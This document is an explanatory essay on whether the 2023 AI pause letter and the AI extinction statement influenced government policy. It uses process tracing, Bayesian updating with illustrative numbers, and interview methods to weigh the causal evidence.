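# Did the 2023 AI Risk Statements Change Government Policy?

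## What did the 2023 statements ask for, and what would count as changing policy?

The 2023 AI risk statements were two public documents in which AI researchers, company executives and other prominent people warned that advanced AI could endanger humanity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter in March. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the extinction statement on 30 May. The statement, a single sentence, put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

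Governments acted soon after the statements. By early November 2023 Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, President Joe Biden had signed a long executive order on AI, and Britain and the United States had both announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. These policies may have been a response to the statements, but some might have come anyway, because ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had already brought AI to the attention of millions of people and their governments. To judge the statements' influence, it helps to know what the organisers wanted and how large a policy change must be to count.

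### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made headlines for its call for a pause, but it also lists requests to governments.

Companies were asked for a pause that covered all the leading labs and that outsiders could verify. The labs were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. If the labs could not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The threshold was vaguer, because there is no agreed measure of which systems are "more powerful than GPT-4". On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring the total computation that goes into a training run, so that a pause would apply only to runs above some limit. Products already on the market could stay there, and most AI research could continue.

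The Future of Life Institute asked governments for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking to distinguish synthetic content from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Its policy brief of 12 April, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), develops most of these requests into proposals that a legislator could use. Independent auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose systems before release. A company would have to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power. Developers of general-purpose systems would carry strict liability, so a victim could claim damages without proving negligence.

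The brief also acknowledges that its recommendations "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts", and governments or legislators had already adopted or proposed versions of several. Britain had an Office for Artificial Intelligence, the EU's draft AI Act required high-risk systems to pass an assessment before deployment, and an American congressman had announced a bill to create an AI commission. A government that later adopted one of the recommendations could therefore have taken the idea from many places.

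The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists, and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a few DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading labs, did not. The institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May.

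Sources disagree about when the letter appeared. The institute dates it 22 March 2023 and marks its anniversaries on that day. But Fortune (2023) described it on 30 March as "published yesterday", and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement by the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he and the others signed. Most likely, the institute put the text up on 22 March to gather signatures under embargo, and the wider public saw it a week later. The institute's FAQ mentions that the embargoed letter leaked onto social media and that people maliciously added false names before the planned release. 29 March is the date to use when judging whether the letter influenced policy, since few officials would have seen it earlier. The British government published its white paper on AI regulation that same day, so the letter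 can hardly have shaped it.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement proposed no policy and did not say who should act. The full text, reproduced in the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), is 22 words long. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a short preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the sentence was meant to "open up discussion". In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, spoke of guardrails, institutions and an effort on the scale of nuclear diplomacy, but the signatories endorsed only the sentence.

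At only 22 words, the statement attracted people who had refused to sign the longer pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out. Geoffrey Hinton, who with Bengio is among the most cited computer scientists alive, signed too, although he had thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China instead. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) counted more than 350 names at the launch. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did any other leader of that company.

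The difference between the texts affects how anyone can test their influence. For the pause letter, one can check which of its requests a government met. Governments can't comply with or defy the extinction statement, but one can check whether official speeches and documents began to mention the idea that AI might cause human extinction.

### Did the signatories expect a pause?

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a course paper, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed something, and the students spoke with 21 in person.

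Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought they, rather than a thousand signatures, would make the difference. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Others just wanted the public to pay attention.

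This is a small sample of people who chose to answer, about a quarter of those the students wrote to. The interviews also took place mainly in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no lab was going to stop, so people may have remembered expecting less than they did. The same doubt applies to the accounts of better-known figures. Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that he had never expected an immediate pause either, and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe having the conversation (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). Yet the institute's FAQ from the week of publication calls a pause among the competing companies, during which they would coordinate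 on safety, "the central hope".

People judge the letter's success by two standards, whether it drew public attention and whether it changed policy. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed, told Analytics India Magazine that the letter had succeeded because it put risk on the public agenda. By that standard it did very well. But attention is the easiest thing for an open letter to win, and winning it does not show that the letter changed policy.

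### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The pause letter (dated 22 March) becomes public; Britain publishes its AI white paper |
| 12 April | The Future of Life Institute publishes its policy brief |
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots |
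| 4 May | The White House meets the heads of leading AI companies |
| 16 May | Altman testifies before a US Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces that it will host an AI safety summit |
| 14 June | The European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act |
| 21 July | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
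| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, speaks of extinction risk from AI; the US Senate holds its first AI Insight Forum |
| 26 October | Britain announces its AI safety institute |
| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order |
| 1–2 November | The Bletchley summit takes place; the United States announces its own institute |

### Five levels of effect

Much of the disagreement about the statements comes from people using "impact" for very different things. It helps to separate five levels, from the weakest effect to the strongest:

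1. *Public attention*: the press covers the issue and ordinary people form views about it.
2. *Official agenda*: governments take the issue up, in hearings, meetings or summits, whatever they then decide.
3. *Wording of policy*: official speeches and documents adopt the ideas or phrases of the statements.
4. *New institutions or rules*: governments create bodies, spend money or impose duties.
5. *Changed conduct by AI companies*: the companies train, test or release models differently.

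Conduct comes last because the risk lies there. A regulator that changes nothing in the labs has not made anyone safer.

The pause letter clearly won public attention. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged after six months that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down, partly because the letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". Opinion polls are weaker evidence of the letter's influence. Tegmark cited one in which two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but without a matching poll from before the letter, nobody can tell how much it changed their views, especially since many Americans were also trying chatbots for the first time that year. The Center for AI Safety described the extinction statement as affirming "growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans already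 thought AI threatened humanity's future.

Governments also took up the issue. Hurst reports in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that the pause letter was cited at a US Senate hearing and received a formal reply from the European Parliament. But the wording governments used mostly echoes the May statement. Von der Leyen's September speech, which the Future of Life Institute celebrated in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, referred to extinction, the subject of the May statement. No major government adopted a pause as policy.

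For institutions and rules, the letter's seven requests to governments make a rough scorecard at the end of 2023.

| Request | Position at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Regulators dedicated to AI | Britain and the United States had announced institutes that test models but cannot forbid a release; EU negotiators had agreed to create an AI Office |
| Tracking of capable systems and computing power | The US executive order required developers of the largest models to report training runs and safety tests |
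| Watermarking | The executive order called for guidance; companies had promised to develop tools |
| Auditing and certification | No general duty in Britain or the United States; assessments of high-risk systems in the agreed EU text |
| Liability for harm | No new general law in Britain or the United States; an EU proposal from 2022 was pending |
| Public money for safety research | British funding for the taskforce |
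| Institutions to handle disruption | The executive order commissioned studies of the labour market, but no new institution |

That is a respectable amount of movement for nine months, but most of it is softer than what the institute had asked for. In September, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and signatory, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been talk and photo opportunities but "No new laws have passed". The executive order came five weeks later, but it was a presidential directive, not a statute. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, welcomed the order, the summit and the EU's AI Act in *The Pause Letter*, but wrote that companies faced "little-to-no legal liability" when people misused their systems to do harm.

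Companies did not pause. Hurst points to Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2, but these are weak examples, because neither model outperformed GPT-4 and the letter asked for a pause in training, not in releases. Google is a better example. It said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. But Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was true, OpenAI may for a while have done roughly what the letter asked, though for its own reasons.

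The voluntary commitments made in July come closest to a change in conduct, though they were only promises. Seven companies said they would, among other things, let outside experts test their models before release. Aguirre told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

### Attribution and contribution

None of this shows yet that the statements caused anything. Saying the letter "led to" a policy can mean that the policy would not have happened without it, which is a claim of *attribution*. It can also mean that the letter was one of several causes that worked together, which is a weaker claim of *contribution*. Attribution depends directly on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the institute had never published the letter and all else had stayed the same.

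"All else" has to mean the world as it stood on the day of publication, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Later events must be free to turn out differently. For example, the extinction statement might never have appeared if the pause letter had not first made the subject respectable. The outcome also has to be defined, because the more exactly one describes a policy, the more likely it is that some detail of it depended on a particular cause. If either statement were removed, Britain would probably still have done something about AI safety in 2023, but it might not have held a summit that November on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

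Since nobody can observe the counterfactual, attribution is a matter of probability. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that a summit had a 30 percent chance of happening without the statements and a 50 percent chance with them. Out of 100 histories that contain the statements, 50 also contain a summit, and 30 of those would have had one anyway. The statements made the difference in the remaining 20. Given that a summit did take place, the chance that it depended on the statements is therefore 20 in 50:

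$$\frac{P(\text{summit}\mid\text{statements})-P(\text{summit}\mid\text{no statements})}{P(\text{summit}\mid\text{statements})}=\frac{0.5-0.3}{0.5}=0.4$$

So a cause can raise the odds of an event considerably and still probably not have been decisive. The calculation also assumes that the two groups of histories are otherwise alike and that the statements never discouraged a government from holding a summit. Not everyone agrees that a public warning can only help. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the company Inflection AI, told Axios that the pause letter's writers had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade, and that this "hurts the cause."

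A statement can also contribute without passing the test for attribution. If ChatGPT's success was enough to prompt a Senate hearing, and the letter supplied some of the questions, then the letter contributed to a hearing that would have happened anyway.

The order of events does not settle either claim. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the release could have alarmed ministers and senators directly, just as it alarmed the people who wrote the letter. Policy would then have followed the letter only because both had the same cause. Some policies were also on their way before anyone wrote a statement. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, told Hurst that the institute had argued from the start, when GPT-3 was the current model, that the Act should cover GPT-type systems. If that argument succeeded, the cause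 might have been years of lobbying rather than the open letter, even though the same organisation was behind both.

Organisers tend to overlook this when they claim credit. The Future of Life Institute's *Developing possible AI rules for the US* describes the April 2023 proposals as "reflected in several Congressional proposals". That shows only that the Congressional proposals were similar and came later, and by the institute's own account the April proposals already had wide support among experts. Some other evidence is stronger. The European Parliament formally replied to the letter, so the letter clearly caused that reply, though a reply is a very minor outcome. A Senate hearing cited the letter, which is evidence that someone taking part knew of it and found it useful. This supports the claim that the letter contributed to that day's discussion, but it does not show whether the senators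 would have met anyway.

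## How does process tracing test whether a statement caused a policy?

Process tracing is a way to test what caused a single event. An investigator writes down the steps by which the supposed cause would have produced the outcome, works out what evidence each step should have left, and looks for it. Political scientists use it to study individual revolutions, wars and laws, where there may be no large group of similar cases to compare. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, in which the suspects are the hypotheses and the clues are the evidence.

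### From publication to decision

An open letter would normally change policy in five steps. The organisers publish it, journalists report it, an official notices it, officials change their advice to ministers, and a minister makes a decision. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) discusses a similar chain for a health care campaign in Ghana, from advocacy through public demand to a change in government policy. Every step in both chains is something a person does, so an investigator can ask what record that person would have made.

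| Step | What it should leave behind | What else could leave the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers publish the letter | A dated text and a list of signatories | Very little |
| Journalists report it | Articles and broadcasts that name the letter | Very little, if they name it |
| An official notices | Forwarded emails, requests for a briefing, meetings with signatories | An official who was already collecting everything on AI |
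| Advice changes | Drafts from before and after publication that differ | A new AI model released in the same weeks |
| A minister decides | Minutes, a written recommendation with reasons, later recollections | A minister who had already decided and wanted a respectable reason |

The last three rows are the hardest to test, because the records are mostly private and other causes could have produced them. The letter might also have influenced policy without going through the press. If a famous signatory telephoned a minister, an investigator who followed only the press coverage would miss the call.

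Dates can rule out many possible causes. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, recommends finding the point at which the outcome became very likely, then focusing on the people involved before then. In his example, the British pension scheme of 1925, Conservative ministers first proposed building up a fund to pay for future pensions. A committee of civil servants rejected the plan because they thought politicians would be tempted to spend the money, and Jacobs found no sign that anyone in government considered it again. Electoral calculation is a poor explanation for this, because the elected ministers had proposed the fund even though a scheme without one was more popular, and the officials who rejected it were unelected.

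For an open letter, the same approach means looking for when a government had more or less settled on a policy, which may be weeks before the announcement. A letter published between those two dates may have influenced the wording but can't have caused the policy, even though it came before the announcement.

People's accounts of their own decisions need more care. Ministers like to give respectable reasons, such as "scientists warned us". Jacobs therefore prefers cabinet minutes and private correspondence to speeches, although officials argue tactically in private too. Memoirs can also mislead, because people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. A minister who backed an AI policy to win votes may later sincerely believe that the letter persuaded her.

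Some political scientists would reject policymakers' own accounts as evidence of why they acted. Collier (2011), in *Teaching Process Tracing*, describes a dispute over Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Tannenwald argued that a moral taboo held policymakers back, and relied partly on their own accounts. Her critic Beck replied that with policymakers "sometimes they tell stories we like, and we are happy, and sometimes not". But some of Tannenwald's evidence came from officials who objected to the taboo, and people seldom invent a constraint that they resent. Similarly, an official who opposed AI regulation and complained that the letter had rushed his colleagues into it would be a more credible witness to the letter's influence than a minister who was grateful for it.

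*Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) suggests that investigators treat testimony only as evidence that a certain person said a certain thing, and ask how likely that person was to say it under each explanation. In the paper's example, a president's adviser tells a researcher that Congress passed a pension reform because the president had appealed to the public. The adviser would say so if it were true, but he might well say the same if the president's chief of staff had bribed members of Congress.

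Even if an investigator finds a trace of every step, the traces show only that the steps happened in order, not that each one caused the next. The philosopher Runhardt, whose objection Wang discusses, found this problem in a study of the Second Chechen War. The study established that foreign fighters arrived, that training camps followed, and that insurgents then turned to suicide bombing, but it had no evidence of what the insurgents would have done without the camps.

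Wang offers what he calls a partial answer, which is to look at the details of the outcome. Different causes may produce the same kind of event, but they usually give it different features. For example, when a state builds a new institution very quickly, a small group at the top was probably behind it, since wide consultation takes time. A six-month halt on training above the level of GPT-4 would be strong evidence of the pause letter's influence, but an audit requirement would be almost none, because so many experts already wanted audits. The extinction statement proposed no policy, so an investigator has even less to compare with the outcome.

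### Four tests

Pieces of evidence differ in how much they can prove. Collier distinguishes four tests by whether a claim must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish the claim. The tests' names come from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The examples below test the claim that an open letter contributed to a policy.

| Test | Is passing necessary? | Is passing sufficient? | Example for an open letter |
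|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The government announces the policy a few weeks after the letter |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The letter's message reached someone who shaped the decision before the government settled it |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | An adviser's memo, which the minister approved, recommends the policy and gives the letter as the reason |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | A complete and honest record of the minister's reasons includes the letter |

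Failing a hoop test rules out a claim. For example, the pause letter could not have shaped the British white paper, because both were published on the same day. Passing the test only means that the claim could still be true. Jacobs cites Alastair Iain Johnston's study of China's turn towards arms control, which found that many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes before the policy changed. Johnston treated this as a hoop test for the claim that contact with new ideas caused the change. The claim passed, but he eventually concluded that such contact could not have been responsible.

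Smoking-gun evidence, such as a memo showing that the statement prompted the policy, would more or less settle the matter. Failing to find such a memo would not rule out influence, because plenty of real influences are never written down in one. Doubly decisive evidence, which would settle the question whether it was found or not, is mostly an ideal, as no government keeps a complete and honest record of its ministers' reasons.

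The labels are rough, and Collier warns against taking them rigidly. Passing a hoop test supports a claim more when fewer false claims would also pass. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, illustrates this with the Indian state of Kerala. If women there have high status, they should do well in literacy and life expectancy, and they do. Few places as poor as Kerala match this, so passing the test gives the claim real support.

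The better known a letter is, the weaker the evidence of its influence when an official is shown to have read it. If an obscure technical report had turned up on a minister's desk a week before a decision, that would be striking. But by April 2023, anyone who worked on AI policy had probably heard of the pause letter, whether or not it influenced them.

Mahoney similarly argues that failing to find a smoking gun should count heavily against a claim if such evidence is normally easy to find. For example, a file that doesn't mention the letter is strong evidence against the letter's influence if officials in that office always note what prompted a proposal, but it means little if they do business by telephone.

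### The Bayesian version

The four tests are extreme cases of something that comes in degrees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers all the cases in between. In its simplest form it uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let $C$ be the claim that the letter contributed to the policy and $E$ a piece of evidence:

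$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid\text{not }C)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which express how plausible the claim was before considering the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Their product is the posterior odds. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

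All the numbers in this worked example are illustrative. An investigator first gives the claim a 20 percent chance of being true, so the prior odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. Three pieces of evidence then arrive, one at a time.

| Evidence | Probability if the letter contributed | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance that the letter contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
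| None yet | – | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| The policy follows soon after the letter | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 24% |
| An official quotes the letter | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.63 | 38% |
| An internal memo cites the letter as the reason | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 6.25 | 86% |

The timing is very weak evidence, although people usually mention it first. Governments were busy with AI that year anyway, so some policy was likely to follow soon after any letter. The quotation is slightly stronger evidence. The memo provides most of the evidence because it would be so surprising to find one if the letter had played no part. This is true even though the investigator would expect to find such a memo only 40 percent of the time if the letter did contribute.

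Now suppose the investigator searches the files and finds no memo. The chance of finding none was 0.6 if the letter contributed and 0.96 if it did not, which gives a ratio of 0.625. The odds drop from 0.63 to 0.39 and the probability from 38 percent to 28, a much smaller change than the 48-point rise that finding the memo would have produced.

The starting figure of 20 percent is a guess. The three ratios multiply to 25, so a starting figure of 5 percent would rise to 57 percent, and one of 50 percent to 96 percent. Fairfield and Charman suggest either running several starting figures or publishing only the ratios and letting readers supply their own.

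Fairfield and Charman also propose measuring evidence in decibels, with each tenfold increase in the ratio adding 10. On this scale the timing is worth 1 decibel, the quotation 3 and the memo 10. The smallest change in sound that people notice is about 3 decibels, so by analogy the timing is too weak to notice. They would reserve "decisive" for about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. The memo falls far short of that, although most people would call it a smoking gun.

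The least reliable numbers in the table are in the "did not" column, because a letter can fail to contribute in many different ways. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a total stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

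An investigator also has to specify the alternative explanations before judging how strongly the official's quotation supports the claim. Perhaps the government had already chosen the policy and wanted respectable support, in which case an official might quote the letter half the time even if it had no influence. Or perhaps the government was acting on advice from its own security services and took no interest in the letter, so the chance of a quotation was only one in ten. If the two explanations are equally likely, the chances average to the 0.3 in the table. If only the first is plausible, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the quotation raises the probability of the claim from 24 percent to 27 percent. If only the second is plausible, the ratio is 6 and the probability rises to 65 percent.

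### Overlapping evidence and missing records

It is tempting to collect a dozen quotations from officials and multiply by 2 for each. This works only if each quotation is news given the ones before it. For two pieces of evidence, the rule is

$$P(E_1\text{ and }E_2\mid C)=P(E_1\mid C)\times P(E_2\mid E_1,C)$$

and the same holds if the claim is false. The last term is the probability of the second item when the first is already known. Suppose that two ministers quote the letter in the same week. Treated as separate, their speeches have a joint ratio of 4 and raise the claim from 24 percent to 56. If both ministers were reading from the same briefing, however, the second speech was almost certain after the first, whether or not the letter had any influence. Its ratio is then close to 1, and the figure stays at 38 percent.

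Fairfield and Charman describe a less obvious case, in which an informant tells a researcher a story in December and the researcher later finds that a newspaper printed it in May. The informant can't have influenced the newspaper, but he may have read it, so the two are not separate confirmations. Much of the material on the 2023 statements could overlap like this, because journalists, campaigners and officials all read the same press releases and coverage, and some of them talked to each other.

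The memo in the worked example could also be weaker evidence than the calculation assumed. Once an official has quoted the letter in public, colleagues may start to mention it in their own papers out of habit. If that raises the chance that a memo cites the letter without being influenced by it from 0.04 to 0.1, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 4 and the final probability from 86 percent to 71.

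Failing to find a memo is evidence only if the search could have found one. The drop from 38 to 28 percent assumed that the investigator could read all the files and would have spotted the memo. If the files are sealed, nobody sees a memo whether it exists or not. The probability of seeing nothing is then 1 either way, so the ratio is 1 and the figure stays at 38 percent. If the search had a 50 percent chance of finding an existing memo, finding nothing lowers the figure to about 34 percent. The weight of the claim "There is no evidence that officials acted on the letter" therefore depends on whether anyone has been able to look. For most government decisions made in 2023, nobody outside government has had full access to the files.

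Missing evidence can also be informative when there was good reason to expect it. In the Holmes story that Collier's article uses, a dog does not bark at an intruder, which suggests that the dog knew the intruder. Jacobs found a similar clue in the records of Germany's first public pension scheme, set up in 1889. Officials discussed pensions at length as a kind of insurance, but there is no record that they considered whether a later government might raid the fund. Officials in other countries worried about this, and the German fund was gone within 30 years. Jacobs takes the missing discussion as a sign that thinking of pensions as insurance had limited what German officials noticed.

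Governments also choose which papers to keep and which to release. If a ministry publishes only the documents that make it look responsive to scientists, the letter will appear in a larger share of the released files than of the full record. An investigator therefore needs to know who selected the files and why.

### When causes work together

So far the letter has either contributed or not, and whatever supported another explanation seemed to count against it. Often it doesn't. In Zaks (2017), *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, the political scientist Sherry Zaks points out that explanations which truly exclude each other are "exceedingly rare" in social science. Rival explanations can stand in four relationships:

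- *Mutually exclusive*: if one is true, the other is false. Either the government settled the policy before the letter appeared or it did not.
- *Coincident*: both causes operate, but independently. A letter may worry one minister while another simply wants to attract investment.
- *Congruent*: the causes interact and produce the outcome together.
- *Inclusive*: one explanation is a broader version of the other. "Public alarm about AI" may include the letter as one source of the alarm.

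Only with the first of these does proof of one explanation disprove the other.

An open letter and a new product are usually congruent explanations for a policy. GPT-4 gave the pause letter its subject, and the letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Millions of people who had tried a chatbot were ready to believe that something important was going on. The letter added what the product lacked, which was an explanation of why it might be dangerous and a list of eminent scientists who thought so. Finding that a minister was already alarmed by ChatGPT is therefore not evidence against the letter's influence. It might even be evidence for it, since someone impressed by the technology is more likely to take a warning about it seriously.

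"The letter mattered too" is still too vague to test. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, reply to Zaks that causes which work together pose no problem for Bayes' rule, provided that the investigator turns the combinations into separate stories of which only one can be true. Their own example concerns stolen elections and the religious and nationalist leaders who mobilise people against dictators. Adapted to the letter and the release of GPT-4, the stories might be these:

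- The release was enough, and the letter made no difference. Plans from before 29 March should look much the same afterwards.
- The letter was enough, and would have worked without the release. Officials should have reacted to the warning while showing little interest in the product.
- Neither was enough alone. Officials should have known about GPT-4 and done nothing until the letter arrived.
- The release was the main cause, and the letter strengthened its effect. A plan that was already under way should have become bigger or faster.
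- Each added something independently. Some officials should have been moved by the product and others by the letter, with little connection between them.

If neither the letter nor the release of GPT-4 was enough alone, the policy required both. Each then deserves full credit, and it makes no sense to divide it between them. If the letter only strengthened the effect of the release, it contributed, but there might well have been a policy without it, probably a smaller or later one.

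Some of these explanations would leave almost the same records. OpenAI released GPT-4 15 days before the pause letter became public. A government reacting to GPT-4 at the normal speed of a civil service would have begun to act around the time the letter appeared. The extinction statement came eleven weeks after GPT-4, so its effects are easier to separate from those of the release, but by then officials had also had two months to absorb the pause letter.

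Bennett and colleagues advise starting with simple explanations and adding complicated ones only if the simple ones fit the evidence badly. This is a sensible guard against overfitting. In this case, though, explanations that combine causes are the plausible ones from the start, and an investigator who tested only "the letter" against "the product" would overlook the possibility that both contributed.

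### Can a formal method do this at all?

Some people who know advocacy well are skeptical of process tracing. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Steven Teles and the former foundation official Mark Schmitt addressed foundations that wanted to know whether their grants had changed policy. They argued that evaluating advocacy is "a form of trained judgment" that depends on the evaluator's feel for the politics and network of trusted contacts.

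Teles and Schmitt's best argument compares the American campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions. Both spent many years and a great deal of money, built broad coalitions and won support from businesses. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly dumb luck. If so, success is weak evidence that a campaign was good. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, and said that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

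They add that no single organisation ever brings about a major reform, though many will claim to have been decisive, and that the people best placed to know what happened have reasons to exaggerate. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who combines official reports with accounts from trusted insiders and known liars, and sometimes learns as much from the lies. They think people who want to turn this work into a formal procedure are seeking the *appearance* of objectivity.

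A defender of process tracing can accept much of this criticism. Much of it is aimed at measures such as report downloads and press mentions, which process tracers don't trust either. The intelligence analyst follows Fairfield and Charman's advice almost exactly when she asks what a source would have said if the story were false. Luck also matters less to whether a statement caused a policy than it does to a foundation deciding whether to pay for the next campaign. If the pause letter happened to arrive in the one week when a minister needed something to announce, it would still have contributed to the announcement, even though that timing would be a bad reason to expect the next letter to work.

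The numbers are harder to defend. Bayes' rule doesn't supply the 0.04 chance of a misleading memo. That estimate has to come from someone who knows how officials write their files, which is the tacit knowledge that Teles and Schmitt have in mind. Fairfield and Charman concede that such figures involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", so a final result of 86 percent looks much more exact than the estimates behind it.

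Writing the numbers down is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two former civil servants might read the same file and disagree about whether the letter mattered. If each offers only a trained judgement, the argument stops there. But filling in the table may show that they disagree only about the memo, because one of them believes that officials routinely cite whatever is in the news to get a proposal past a minister. They can check this by reading other memos from the same office.

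## What can interviews and experiments with policymakers show?

Without full access to the files, researchers who want to know why a government acted usually have to ask the people who were there. Interviews can reveal a telephone call that nobody wrote down, but people can also sincerely give detailed accounts that are wrong. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose which politicians receive a message and then record what they do. Researchers could not have tested the pause letter this way, because they could not have kept it from a randomly chosen group of politicians.

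### Ask about the decision first

A researcher studying whether the pause letter influenced a government's decision to hold a summit may learn more from the civil servant who wrote the first proposal than from the minister. The civil servant knows what was in the proposal and has less of a reputation to protect. It also helps to interview someone who argued against the summit and lost, because that person has no reason to make the decision sound wise.

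Interviewers should ask about the decision first and mention the letter only late in the interview. They can ask when the idea of a summit first came up, who raised it, and what changed between the first draft and the last. An official who brings up the letter unprompted gives much better evidence than one who agrees that it played some part after the interviewer names it, because most people will politely find a role for anything an interviewer seems interested in. When interviewers do name the letter, they can also name GPT-4 and the meetings with company heads, so that the letter is only one possible answer.

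Dates are the easiest thing to check afterwards. An official who remembers a discussion of the published letter in February must be mistaken, because the letter only became public on 29 March. Researchers can catch such mistakes by checking diaries, meeting registers and dated drafts.

The *bellwether method* relies even more on unprompted answers. The Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes how its evaluators developed the method to find out whether a campaign for universal preschool was gaining ground in California. A bellwether is an influential person whose job involves following many policy issues, such as a legislator, an editor or a business leader. The interviewees knew only that the conversation would cover education policy for children. The interviewers first asked which three issues of any kind were at the top of the state's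 agenda. They raised universal preschool only later, when they asked how likely the state was to adopt it within five years.

In *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, Coffman and Reed say that at least half the sample should have no special connection with the issue. The evaluators interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, so they could see whether preschool had become a higher priority.

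Coffman and Reed argue that when people with no stake in an issue know about it, advocates are more likely to deserve the credit. That is reasonable for preschool policy, but it would not have worked for AI in 2023, because a business leader who named AI as a top issue that April might have done so just from using ChatGPT. The details of the answers could still have been useful. Concern about a dangerous race between labs would have pointed more towards the letter than concern about cheating in schools or lost jobs, which people might have had after only trying a chatbot.

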